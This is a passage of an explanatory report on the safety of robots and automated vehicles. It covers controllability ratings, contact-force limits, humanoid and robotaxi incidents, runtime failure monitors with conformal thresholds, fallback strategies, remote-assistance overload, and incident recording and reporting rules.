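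### Controllability without a driver

Brewer and colleagues studied lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. If the system cuts out without warning while the driver is watching the road, the driver can take over the steering, and the hazard gets level B. If the driver has stopped paying attention, or the car is automated at Level 3 or above, the same fault gets level D. The table shows how this can happen, since changing controllability from C1 to C3 raises a hazard rated S3 and E4 from level B to level D.

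Brewer and colleagues chose C3 for all Level 4 and 5 vehicles because some have no steering wheel or pedals, and because no rule required a backup system that could take over. Even a driver who is present may react slowly. They cite simulator studies in which less than an hour of automated driving added 0.8 to 1.5 seconds to drivers' braking responses. At 65 mph, a car travels 23 to 44 metres during that added delay. When lane centring steers the car out of its lane, the hazard is rated level D even with an attentive driver.

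Pedestrians and other drivers can react to a driverless car, but *STEAM & MoSAFE* notes that they can often do little. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore propose rating how reliably the vehicle itself can reach a safe condition before the hazard causes harm, and measuring how well people nearby can anticipate its movements. Neither proposal is part of the ISO 26262 standard.

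Assuming the worst controllability everywhere makes parts more expensive to develop and harder to reuse. *Controllability and Driving Automation* (2025) describes this complaint from makers whose parts contribute nothing to automation and fail in the same ways as before, but face stricter requirements once they go into an automated car. However, an old fault may well be more dangerous if nobody can take the wheel.

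### One missed hand in three workplaces

Suppose that three robots use the same vision model, and that it fails to recognise a human hand once in every 1,000 encounters.

A sorting arm behind a fence can make this error repeatedly without hurting anyone, because no hand is within its reach. The fence lowers exposure but does not reduce the arm's strength. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a 2018 death in which a worker adjusted a sensor in a robot cell, watched two complete cycles to check it, and went in during the third. The arm came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a probe. Nothing in the account suggests that the arm had learned its movements.

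If the sorting arm shares a bench with people, its force matters. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016, gives limits for contact between industrial robots and people. They include both a force in newtons (N) and a pressure in newtons per square centimetre, for contact that traps part of the body:

| Part of the body | Force | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² |
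| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Back of the hand | 140 N | about 190–200 N/cm² |

A brief impact may reach twice these values if the person has room to recoil, except on the head. The pressure limits come from tests that measured when healthy adult volunteers began to feel pain. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the specification. It also replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because an otherwise safe arm becomes dangerous when someone fits it with a blade. The standard does not cover household or surgical robots.

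With a padded gripper, the sorting arm might press on a hand with 100 N over 10 square centimetres. The pressure is 10 N/cm², well within the limit, and the person can pull away. The kitchen robot is chopping onions with a knife whose edge is a hundredth of a millimetre wide. If 2 centimetres of that edge press on a hand with 10 N, a tenth of the sorting arm's force, the contact area is 0.002 square centimetres. The pressure is then 5,000 N/cm², about 25 times the limit, and the knife cuts the hand.

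A surgical robot that fails to detect a hand could trap an assistant's fingers beside the operating table. During hand surgery, it could cut a tendon it had not identified. The anaesthetised patient cannot pull away, so controllability is as poor as in a car with no driver. These examples concern future robots, because surgeons at consoles direct most of today's surgical robots.

The rate of adverse events in robotic surgery varies with the type of operation. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) examined 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration received between 2000 and 2013. They included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries, and about three-quarters of the reports concerned device malfunctions. Gynaecology and urology had 106.3 injuries, deaths and switches to another technique per 100,000 procedures, while heart, chest, head and neck surgery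 had 232.9, or 2.2 times as many.

Surgeons working near the heart have less room for error, but their patients may also be sicker, and hospitals had done fewer of these operations with robots. The reports do not show how much each factor contributed. They also omit unreported events, and a death in the records does not prove the robot caused it. The figures are old and concern robots that surgeons controlled, so we cannot use them to predict how often a surgical robot controlled by a learned policy would fail.

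### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping whenever something seems wrong suits a sorting arm. Schildbach notes that ISO 26262 was written mainly for functions that can safely switch off after a fault, such as a driver aid that hands full control back to the driver. A driverless car can't switch off in this way because it has nobody to hand control to.

If a self-driving car stops in a freeway lane, the danger is that a vehicle will hit it from behind. A driver approaching at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 100 metres to stop, compared with 26 metres at 25 mph. Shinde and colleagues distinguish between what a fallback is designed to do and what it can achieve in a particular place. A car designed to pull onto the shoulder cannot do so if the shoulder is blocked. Pulling over can also do harm. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian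 and then dragged her as it pulled over towards the kerb.

Cutting the power to a two-legged humanoid can also be dangerous. In a Wall Street Journal report from a Chicago trade fair in mid-2026, republished by Mint, a safety engineer warned that a humanoid that loses power can fall and crush someone. Some models weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). If an 80-kilogram robot has its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases about 700 joules, about as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from 7 metres. Only part of that energy would reach a person underneath, but a child could still be badly hurt.

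Makers have tried different ways to reduce the danger of falls. Neura Robotics says that its 176-pound humanoid tries to recover its balance and, if that fails, collapses onto itself instead of toppling. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which makes a fall much less likely. Agility's robots at a car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage. The makers told the newspaper they knew of no serious injury or death caused by a humanoid, but this is weak evidence of safety because so few humanoids work close to people. An international standard on humanoid stability is due by mid-2028.

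If a surgical robot freezes, it may leave an instrument clamped on tissue or a blood vessel half sealed. In the reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues examined, surgical teams switched to a non-robotic technique in 7.3% of events and restarted the system in 3.1%. Both take time while the patient is under anaesthetic. Whether the robot should hold still, let go or withdraw depends on what the instrument was doing when the fault occurred.

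### Humanoid incidents in 2026

Videos of humanoid robots hitting or nearly hitting people spread widely in 2026. In most of them, viewers can see the danger clearly but can tell very little about what caused it.

In March, a dancing robot at a hot-pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, knocked things off a table. Employees said somebody had accidentally selected a high-energy routine, according to ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026). KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* reports that it took three employees to restrain the robot, and that nobody knew whether a software glitch was involved. If the employees were right, the robot performed the selected routine correctly but was too close to a table to do so safely.

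At an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, a humanoid robot performing martial arts hit a kindergarten boy in the stomach with a spinning kick when he leaned towards it. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) identifies the robot as a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and reports that the boy was not seriously hurt. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". That is plausible for a programmed routine. If a robot plays back a kick without checking who is in range, a barrier would protect children better than training the kick further.

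Lim says, without giving a source, that a G1 kicks with a force of about 100 N. That is slightly below the ISO/TS 15066 limit for trapping an adult's abdomen, yet the boy crouched down in pain. Either the figure is too low, or a limit based on adult volunteers is too high for small children, or both.

Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) describes another G1 in China, which turned unexpectedly towards the front row during a dance and hit a child in the face with its arm. Infobae attributes such incidents to technical faults or programming errors but cites no investigation of this one.

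In September, a humanoid robot in China kicked towards its engineer. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* reports that this happened at a public demonstration and that the kick knocked a remote control from his hands. HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα*, which apparently describes the same video, reports that it happened in a laboratory in Shaoxing and that the robot kicked away his phone. Khaama Press reports no injuries and no announced cause.

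In a Russian electronics shop, a customer pushed a humanoid robot, which then moved towards him, flailing its arms and legs. Many viewers took this for revenge. Kiến Thức's *Robot Nga gây tranh cãi khi lao về phía khách hàng* points out that a robot may also step forward and swing its arms to recover its balance, and that nobody has published an official cause. It adds that cutting the motors after a collision could make the robot fall on someone, while leaving them on lets a mistaken movement continue.

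None of these accounts establishes that a learned control policy failed in an unfamiliar situation. They are better evidence about severity, since in several cases only distance or a quick reaction prevented an injury.

### Speed and injury in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was travelling at 17 mph. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet before it. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car braked and struck her near its front right headlight. She fell, walked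 to the kerb and reported minor injuries. The NTSB's account gives no impact speed or probable cause.

Impact speed strongly affects how badly a pedestrian is injured, because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (Tefft, 2011) used American crash data to estimate that a pedestrian struck by a car has an average risk of severe injury of 10% at 16 mph, 25% at 23 mph and 50% at 31 mph. These averages do not apply to a nine-year-old, whose head is closer to the height of the bonnet.

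*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's published account. Waymo says that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. The NTSB's account does not include a comparison with a human driver.

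The comparison also seems to start when the girl came into view, but a careful driver might already have been going more slowly past a school at drop-off time. With steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever the starting speed. On Waymo's figures, that fall was at least 17² − 6² = 253. The square of 15 is only 225, so by this rough estimate, a car going 2 mph slower, at 15 mph, would have stopped before reaching her if it had started braking at the same point. The estimate relies on an impact speed that investigators have not confirmed.

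NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an evaluation of whether the car was cautious enough, given the children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. Even if a car reacts faster than any human could, it may have been driving too fast for the street.

### What average success rates hide

Tests of robot arms usually report the percentage of attempts that succeeded. Every failure counts the same, whether the arm missed a bowl by a centimetre or threw it at someone. An attempt may count as a success even if the arm broke a glass while putting the bowl on the shelf.

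A harm-weighted score multiplies the number of errors in each class by a weight for that class, then adds the results. Suppose that two robots each attempt a task 1,000 times. Robot A succeeds 950 times, and its 50 failures are all minor. Robot B succeeds 980 times, with 18 minor failures and 2 severe ones. If a minor failure counts as 1 and a severe one as 100, A scores 50 and B scores 18 + 2 × 100 = 218, so B has the higher success rate but more than four times the harm score. If a severe failure counts as only 10, B scores 38, which is better than A. B scores worse than A whenever a severe failure counts as more than 16. Readers can't tell which weights were chosen from the total alone, so testers should also publish the number of errors in each class.

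Weighting errors by severity cannot make up for too few attempts. If a robot makes no severe errors in 50 attempts, its true rate of severe errors could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without a severe error. Few laboratories can run that many attempts with physical robots, and nobody should run them with real knives near people's hands.

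Another approach is to base test cases on known injuries. The ASIMOV benchmark, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), draws partly on American hospital injury reports to test whether the AI models that direct robots can recognise undesirable actions. The best result was 84.3% agreement with the desired answers, achieved with a set of written rules to guide the model. ASIMOV-2.0, released later in 2025, turns injury reports into generated images and videos of scenes that become dangerous, and tests whether a model recognises when to intervene.

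These benchmarks concentrate on situations that hurt people, but an overall score on them is an average. A model could get 84.3% by missing only trivial hazards or by missing the deadliest ones. The benchmarks also test a model's judgement rather than the robot's movements. A model may correctly answer that a robot shouldn't hand hot coffee to a toddler, but the arm it directs may still spill the coffee on a toddler the robot did not detect.

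## Detecting an unfamiliar situation and falling back safely

No test can cover every scene in which a robot might spill hot coffee on someone. Many designs therefore add a monitor, which is separate software that checks the robot while it works. Because a monitor doesn't improve the control policy, it prevents harm only if it raises an alarm early enough and the robot then does something safer than what it was about to do.

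### From a score to an alarm

A typical monitor repeatedly computes a score during a run from the camera images, the actions that the control policy proposes, or both. A higher score means that failure looks more likely. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor triggers a fallback.

A low threshold catches more failures but interrupts more good runs. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the threshold using successful runs alone, so nobody has to make a robot fail hundreds of times to collect examples. An engineer records n successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these n numbers. If the engineer wants false alarms in at most a fraction α of successful runs, the threshold is the k-th smallest number, where

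k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 100 and α = 0.05, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, so the threshold is the 96th smallest score.

If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall into any of the 101 gaps below, between and above the 100 recorded scores. Five of those gaps lie above the 96th-lowest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5/101, just under 5%.

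This limit is an average over all the sets of 100 runs that the engineer might have recorded. One set may, by luck, give a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 3% or 8%. Very small sets can't support a strict limit. With 10 runs and α = 0.05, the threshold would be the 11th smallest of 10 scores, which doesn't exist. The lowest limit that 10 runs can support is 1 in 11, or about 9%, and a 5% limit takes at least 19 runs.

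The guarantee does not limit missed failures. A monitor that scored runs at random would meet the 5% limit and miss about 95% of failures. The guarantee also holds only while conditions match those of the recorded runs. In a new kitchen, even successful runs may score above the threshold, so the guarantee can fail in the unfamiliar situations that engineers want the monitor to handle.

### Unfamiliar situations that a robot can handle

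A simple score measures how much the current images differ from those of successful runs. It can cause false alarms because robots can cope with many unfamiliar situations. Agia tested several monitors on a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box. When the box's size and shape differed from those in training, the control policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, but three monitors that measured image similarity flagged all of those successes as failures. A household robot with such a monitor might stop working because of a harmless change, such as a new tablecloth.

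Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, propose a monitor called FIPER that raises an alarm only when two signals agree. The first measures novelty with a pair of neural networks. One has random parameters that never change, and engineers train the other to reproduce its outputs on images from successful runs. The novelty score is the difference between the two networks' outputs, which is small on images similar to the training images and larger on unfamiliar ones.

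The second signal measures how scattered the proposed actions are. FIPER works with control policies that generate actions partly at random, so it can draw many proposals for the same situation. If an obstacle is ahead, half the proposals may pass it on the left and half on the right, and either route works. But if the proposals scatter in all directions, training has probably not prepared the policy for this situation. FIPER measures the scatter as entropy, which stays low when the proposals form a few tight clusters, however far apart the clusters are.

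FIPER adds up each score over the last few steps, so that one odd image has less effect. It raises an alarm if both totals exceed their thresholds. A new tablecloth should raise the novelty score, but if the robot can still do its task, the proposed actions should stay clustered and FIPER should not raise an alarm.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). They set up the monitor with 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The table gives averages over the five tasks.

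| Alarm when | Type of threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals are high | Separate for each moment | 91% | 35% |
| Both signals are high | Conformal band | 72% | 16% |
| Either signal is high | Separate for each moment | 100% | 95% |
| Either signal is high | Constant conformal threshold | 93% | 57% |

The 91% in the first row is 92% in the conference version by Römer and colleagues. This figure depends on a threshold that the conformal guarantee does not cover. The threshold limits false alarms at each moment separately, and a long run has many chances for one. The conformal band limits false alarms over the whole run, but FIPER missed 28% of failures when using it.

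Even with the band, FIPER flagged 16% of successful runs, although Römer and colleagues had set the limit between 1% and 10%. One likely reason is that some of the successful runs took place under deliberately changed conditions. Römer and colleagues also used the same runs to train the novelty score and to set the thresholds, which strictly speaking breaks the guarantee.

FIPER's balanced accuracy varied a lot between tasks. It was 96% on pushing the chair but only 66% on sorting blocks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of failures detected and the percentage of successful runs not flagged as failures, so guessing scores 50%.

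### Erratic movement and lack of progress

Agia's own monitor, Sentinel, looks for two kinds of failure. In the first, the robot moves erratically. Many control policies generate a sequence of actions, carry out the first few, and then generate a new sequence that overlaps the old one. For example, a policy might generate 16 actions, carry out 8 and generate another 16, so the last 8 actions of the old sequence cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. If the overlapping actions keep differing, the robot is probably switching back and forth between plans. Sentinel adds up the differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a conformal threshold.

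In the second kind of failure, the robot moves smoothly but makes no progress on the task, for example because it has stalled or is putting an object in the wrong place. To detect this, Sentinel sends a vision-language model a video of the run so far, a description of the task and the time elapsed, and the model judges whether the robot is failing. The model needs the video, since GPT-4o classed every successful box-closing run as a failure when Agia gave it only a single image.

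Agia reports that Sentinel detected more than 97% of failures across simulated and real tasks. The disagreement score alone caught 44% of the smooth failures, and adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%. In a test with a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all 10 failures and wrongly flagged one of 10 successful runs. Because the test included only 10 failures, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

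GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. This may be acceptable for a robot that has stalled, but it's far too slow for one that is about to hit someone. Agia notes that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and is not designed to predict them.

### Newer monitors and changed conditions

A monitor can detect danger earlier by predicting the outcome of an action before the robot takes it. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained one network to score camera images for risk and another to predict, in compressed form, what the camera will show after the robot's next actions. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current scene or the predicted one looks too risky.

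On a real robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. Liu and colleagues also ran FIPER on the same recordings, where it scored 51%, 76% and 80%. Its result on the cloth was hardly better than guessing and much weaker than its inventors had reported for their own tasks. The comparison favours ReAP somewhat, because ReAP learned from both failed and successful runs, whereas FIPER needs no examples of failure. ReAP's alarms had no effect on the robot in these tests, so the results don't show how many failures a fallback would have prevented.

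In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to keep a monitor's thresholds reliable when conditions change. They added runs with clutter, extra objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data of an existing monitor, which estimates risk from the control policy's internal signals. Detection improved in simulation and on a real robot arm.

The improved monitor was still weak on the real arm. Rajaprakash and colleagues report its F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that were correct. For the control policy π0, the new data raised the score from 0.41 to 0.54, but flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73. For a related policy, π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for flagging every run. A constant alarm gets a high F1 score when failures are common, as they were here,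 so the comparison is somewhat harsh, but a monitor that scores below a constant alarm on any reasonable measure isn't ready to protect people.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also acknowledge that the added data doesn't restore the formal guarantee. Detection may get worse again if the robot meets a kind of change that the extra runs didn't include.

### Rare danger and frequent false alarms

Failures were common in all of these tests. In Agia's chair test, half the runs failed, and 10 of Sentinel's 11 alarms were correct. A robot good enough to sell should run into danger far less often, so most of its alarms would be false even if the monitor were just as good.

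Suppose that one episode in 10,000 is dangerous. The monitor detects 91% of dangerous episodes and raises a false alarm in 5% of harmless ones, which is far better than the 35% that FIPER had when it detected 91%. On average, 10,000 episodes produce:

true alarms = 1 × 0.91 = 0.91

false alarms = 9,999 × 0.05 ≈ 500

The monitor raises about 500 false alarms for each dangerous episode. Because it misses some of those episodes, there are about 550 false alarms for each true one, so the chance that an alarm is real is about 0.2%. With FIPER's false-alarm rate of 35%, there would be about 3,500 false alarms for each dangerous episode.

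Even if the detector caught every dangerous episode, there would still be 500 false alarms for each true one. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce that number to about 11 if detection stayed at 91%. But a conformal limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 successful runs, and Agia and Römer and their colleagues used 10 for each real task.

Engineers could also add a second monitor and act only when both raise an alarm. If the second monitor had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, false alarms would fall from 500 to 25, while detection would fall from 91% to 83%. In practice, false alarms would probably fall by less, because two monitors that use the same camera are liable to make the same mistakes.

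How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much delay, work or harm each one causes. If an alarm makes a kitchen robot pause for five seconds, 550 false alarms add up to 46 minutes of waiting, which most people would accept to prevent one bad burn. If each alarm takes 30 seconds of a remote worker's time, 550 take more than four and a half hours. If each alarm stops a car on a freeway, the false alarms may do more harm than the one true alarm prevents. So it makes sense to give each fallback its own threshold, with a low one for slowing down and a higher one for anything more disruptive or risky.

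### Choosing a fallback

The table compares the main options.

| Fallback | Where it works well | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A robot that is stable at rest and out of everyone's way | Tasks in which stopping is itself dangerous |
| Slow down | The danger is uncertain and more time would help | The robot is still heading into the danger |
| Retreat | The robot has just come along a clear path | Someone has stepped into that path, or the robot is holding something hazardous |
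| Simple verified controller | The danger is one that engineers analysed in advance | The robot is already outside the conditions that the proof covers |
| Ask a person | The robot can wait safely for an answer | The person is wrong, slow or busy |

Slowing down gives the monitor more time and reduces the force of any impact, but it is rarely enough by itself. The Waymo car in San Antonio slowed for the floodwater and then drove into it.

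A verified controller performs only simple actions, such as braking in a straight line or keeping a drone level, so engineers can prove that it will keep the robot safe if it takes over under certain conditions. The monitor has to hand over control while those conditions still hold. For example, a wheeled robot moving at 1.5 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 1.5² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.56 metres to stop.

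The robot also keeps moving while the monitor computes its score. Liu and colleagues measured 225 milliseconds per FIPER check, including the control policy's computing time. In that time the wheeled robot would travel another 0.34 metres, so it would need at least 0.9 metres of clear floor. The 14-second wait for GPT-4o would add 21 metres. The proof assumes correct measurements, and a braking controller can't brake for a glass door that the sensors missed.

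Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, tested a sequence of three fallbacks on real robot arms. Their monitor compares each camera image with a library of images from normal runs and raises an alarm if even the closest match is too different. The arm first pauses for four or five seconds. If the image still looks abnormal, the arm moves about 2 centimetres, which changes the view slightly and may clear a false alarm. If that doesn't work, it returns to a starting position from which earlier attempts tended to succeed, and tries again.

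On 467 test images, the monitor detected 82.3% of the abnormal ones, and 73.8% of its alarms were correct. The first task was to reach a door handle while the experimenters interfered, for instance by putting a hand in front of the camera. The arm failed all 20 attempts without the monitor and fallbacks, but succeeded in 15 with them. Restarting accounted for nine of those successes, and pausing and the small movement for three each.

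In the second task, a robot running a general-purpose control policy had to put a toy apple in a bowl. Success rose from 12 of 25 attempts to 15 of 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experimenters removed each disturbance after five to eight seconds, which helps any fallback that takes up time, but a spill or a broken glass would still be there after the pause.

The failures in the door task show why a camera alone may not be enough. Most of them happened because the monitor missed a problem and the arm hit the handle. A force sensor might have detected the contact. The monitor also raised false alarms when the arm's own movement blurred the image. Restarting did no harm on a laboratory table, but an arm that pulled back in the same way while holding a hot pan could hurt someone.

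### When the fallback is a person

A person can make sense of scenes that no monitor or control policy has been trained on, so robotaxi companies rely on remote assistance. That assistance can fail through error, delay or overload, so it should get the same scrutiny as any other safety component.

An agent's error can undo a robot's cautious decision. In January 2026, an agent's wrong answer led a stopped Waymo car to drive past a school bus. False alarms probably make such errors more likely, because an agent who has approved hundreds of harmless scenes may look less carefully at the next one.

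Delay limits when remote assistance is useful. Even with a fast connection, a remote agent needs several seconds to look at the scene and choose an answer. That can help a car waiting at a blocked road, but not one with a child running out in front of it. The robot must be somewhere safe before it asks for help, or have a fallback that does not depend on the answer.

Overload of remote assistance is the hardest problem to find in ordinary testing, because it appears only when many robots need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and it later said they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote assistance to confirm it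 was safe to go. The requests arrived faster than the agents could answer them, and cars waited in streets that were already congested. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it the next day.

Asking for confirmation was a reasonable precaution when one car met a broken traffic light, but it failed when a power cut put much of the fleet in the same unfamiliar situation at once. Waymo said it had introduced these checks when its operations were smaller. It said it would now give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce requests, but it also removes a human check from some crossings, so the cars have to handle those crossings safely on their own.

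In early 2026, Senator Edward Markey opened an inquiry into how self-driving companies use remote operators. Waymo told him that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars.

Suppose each of the 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. These requests would keep an average of 25 of the 70 agents busy. But if a power cut made 600 cars ask within the same minute, the agents could answer only 140 requests a minute, and the last car would wait more than four minutes. Many of the cars would then need to ask again at the next junction where the traffic lights were out.

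The hourly rate and the 30 seconds are assumptions, because the companies in Markey's inquiry did not disclose how often their vehicles ask for help. Without that figure, outsiders can't work out how large an emergency a remote team could handle. A regulator could ask for the figure and require a company to rehearse a citywide power cut with its real staffing levels.

Remote teams that support other kinds of robot could also be overloaded, especially if a faulty update or a network failure affected thousands of robots at once. A household robot can often wait safely with its arms lowered until somebody answers, but a surgical robot would need a qualified person in the room because a patient can't be left waiting.

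## Reporting and investigating an incident

Monitors and remote agents will not prevent every incident. To prevent a repeat, the maker has to find out why the incident happened, and its chances of doing so depend heavily on what the robot was already recording.

### What a robot should record

Suppose a kitchen robot tips a pan of hot oil over someone. Engineers will need its sensor readings, which show what it could have detected. They will also need its internal estimates, such as how it classified each object and where it predicted each person would move, because a robot can have a clear image of a hand and still label it a towel. They need the action the control policy selected, the movement the motors made, and any messages between the robot and people. They also need a copy of the exact software the robot was running, including the network's parameters, because an update may replace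 it before anyone investigates.

In Tempe, investigators could explain the Uber car's late reaction because its data included the changing labels that the software gave Elaine Herzberg. In Austin, the NTSB had both the query that the car sent to a remote agent about the school bus and the agent's answer. With only video, investigators would have seen the car stop for the bus and then drive past it, and they might have blamed the perception software.

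The records need a common clock. If the camera's clock runs half a second ahead of the planner's, a planner that reacted late may appear to have reacted on time. Some control policies generate actions partly at random, so engineers may be unable to reproduce a run unless the robot stored the random numbers it used.

Storage limits how much data a robot can keep. A two-megapixel colour camera taking 30 images a second produces about 180 megabytes of uncompressed data per second, and a robot may carry several. A common solution is to record detailed data in a loop that overwrites itself unless something triggers a save. If only a collision triggers a save, the robot will overwrite its record of a near miss.

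Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal data. They argued that without one, nobody could reliably establish why a robot caused an accident or who was accountable. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues turned the idea into a draft open standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). The standard describes a device or software module that securely records sensor data, motor data and control decisions. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that they had tested recorders on two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO.

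*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) argues that driverless cars, healthcare robots and toys would need separate standards. It also describes plans to stage three accidents, with people playing the victims, witnesses and investigators. Such rehearsals could show which data is missing before a real accident happens.

A recorder is less informative in an end-to-end robot, because the log may contain only images and movements. Investigators then have to work out by experiment how the images led to the movements.

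Rules for cars are more specific than those for most robots. American rules on event data recorders specify what a device must store if a maker fits one, including speed and braking in the seconds before a crash. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a record of when the system switched on or off and when it asked the driver to take over. This record shows whether the system or the driver was in control, but little about why the car acted as it did. California law requires automated vehicles to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years. The requirement does not cover the seconds after a collision, when a robot may do further harm.

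### Who must report, and how soon

In the United States, NHTSA collects crash reports under an order it first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), has been in force since 16 June 2025. It applies to named makers and operators of automated vehicles, and to makers of driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises. These companies must report a qualifying crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended.

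The table compares this order with rules that may apply to other robots.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Standing General Order, serious crashes | Maker or operator | Death, transport to hospital, a struck pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag, or a tow-away (automated vehicles only) | 5 days after notice |
| US Standing General Order, other crashes of automated vehicles | Maker or operator | Damage above $1,000, or less if the vehicle hit something or crashed alone | 15th of the month after notice |
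| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| US workplace rules | Employer | Death, admission to hospital, amputation or loss of an eye | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the rest |
| UK workplace rules | Employer or person in control of the premises | Death, listed injuries and listed dangerous occurrences | Notice without delay, report within 10 days |
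| US medical-device rules | Maker | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | Usually 30 days |

Under the Standing General Order, the reporting deadline runs from the day a company has notice of the crash, and an unverified media report counts as notice. The previous version of the order gave companies one day to report the worst crashes. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA says that this rule forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. It adds that most companies contact it directly about serious crashes anyway. In Santa Monica, for example, Waymo told NHTSA about the injured girl on the day of the crash. Five days later, Waymo filed the formal report and NHTSA opened its investigation.

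NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company may ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was inside its operating domain, and the written account of what happened. Outsiders need these items to judge whether a crash repeats an earlier one.

The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. It covers only high-risk systems, and an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for those systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, so the duty should have little effect before then. Road vehicles fall mostly outside the Act's direct requirements, and makers of surgical robots will report injuries under medical-device law instead.

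Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate a serious incident and to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. This matters for robots that use learned models, because a well-meant overnight update could erase the version that failed.

Workplace rules require faster reporting, but they place the duty on the employer. If a robot arm crushes a worker's hand in Ohio, the factory has to tell the safety regulator, but the arm's maker may hear about it late or never. Meanwhile, other factories could be running the same software.

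### Dangerous acts without a crash

The Standing General Order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The order therefore does not require a report when a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

NHTSA learned of that problem from a media report from Atlanta. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, the document that opened its investigation, lists that one report and no crashes. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, points out that most of the known cases came from Austin because school buses there carry enforcement cameras. In a city without such cameras, the same behaviour could easily go unnoticed by everyone except the company.

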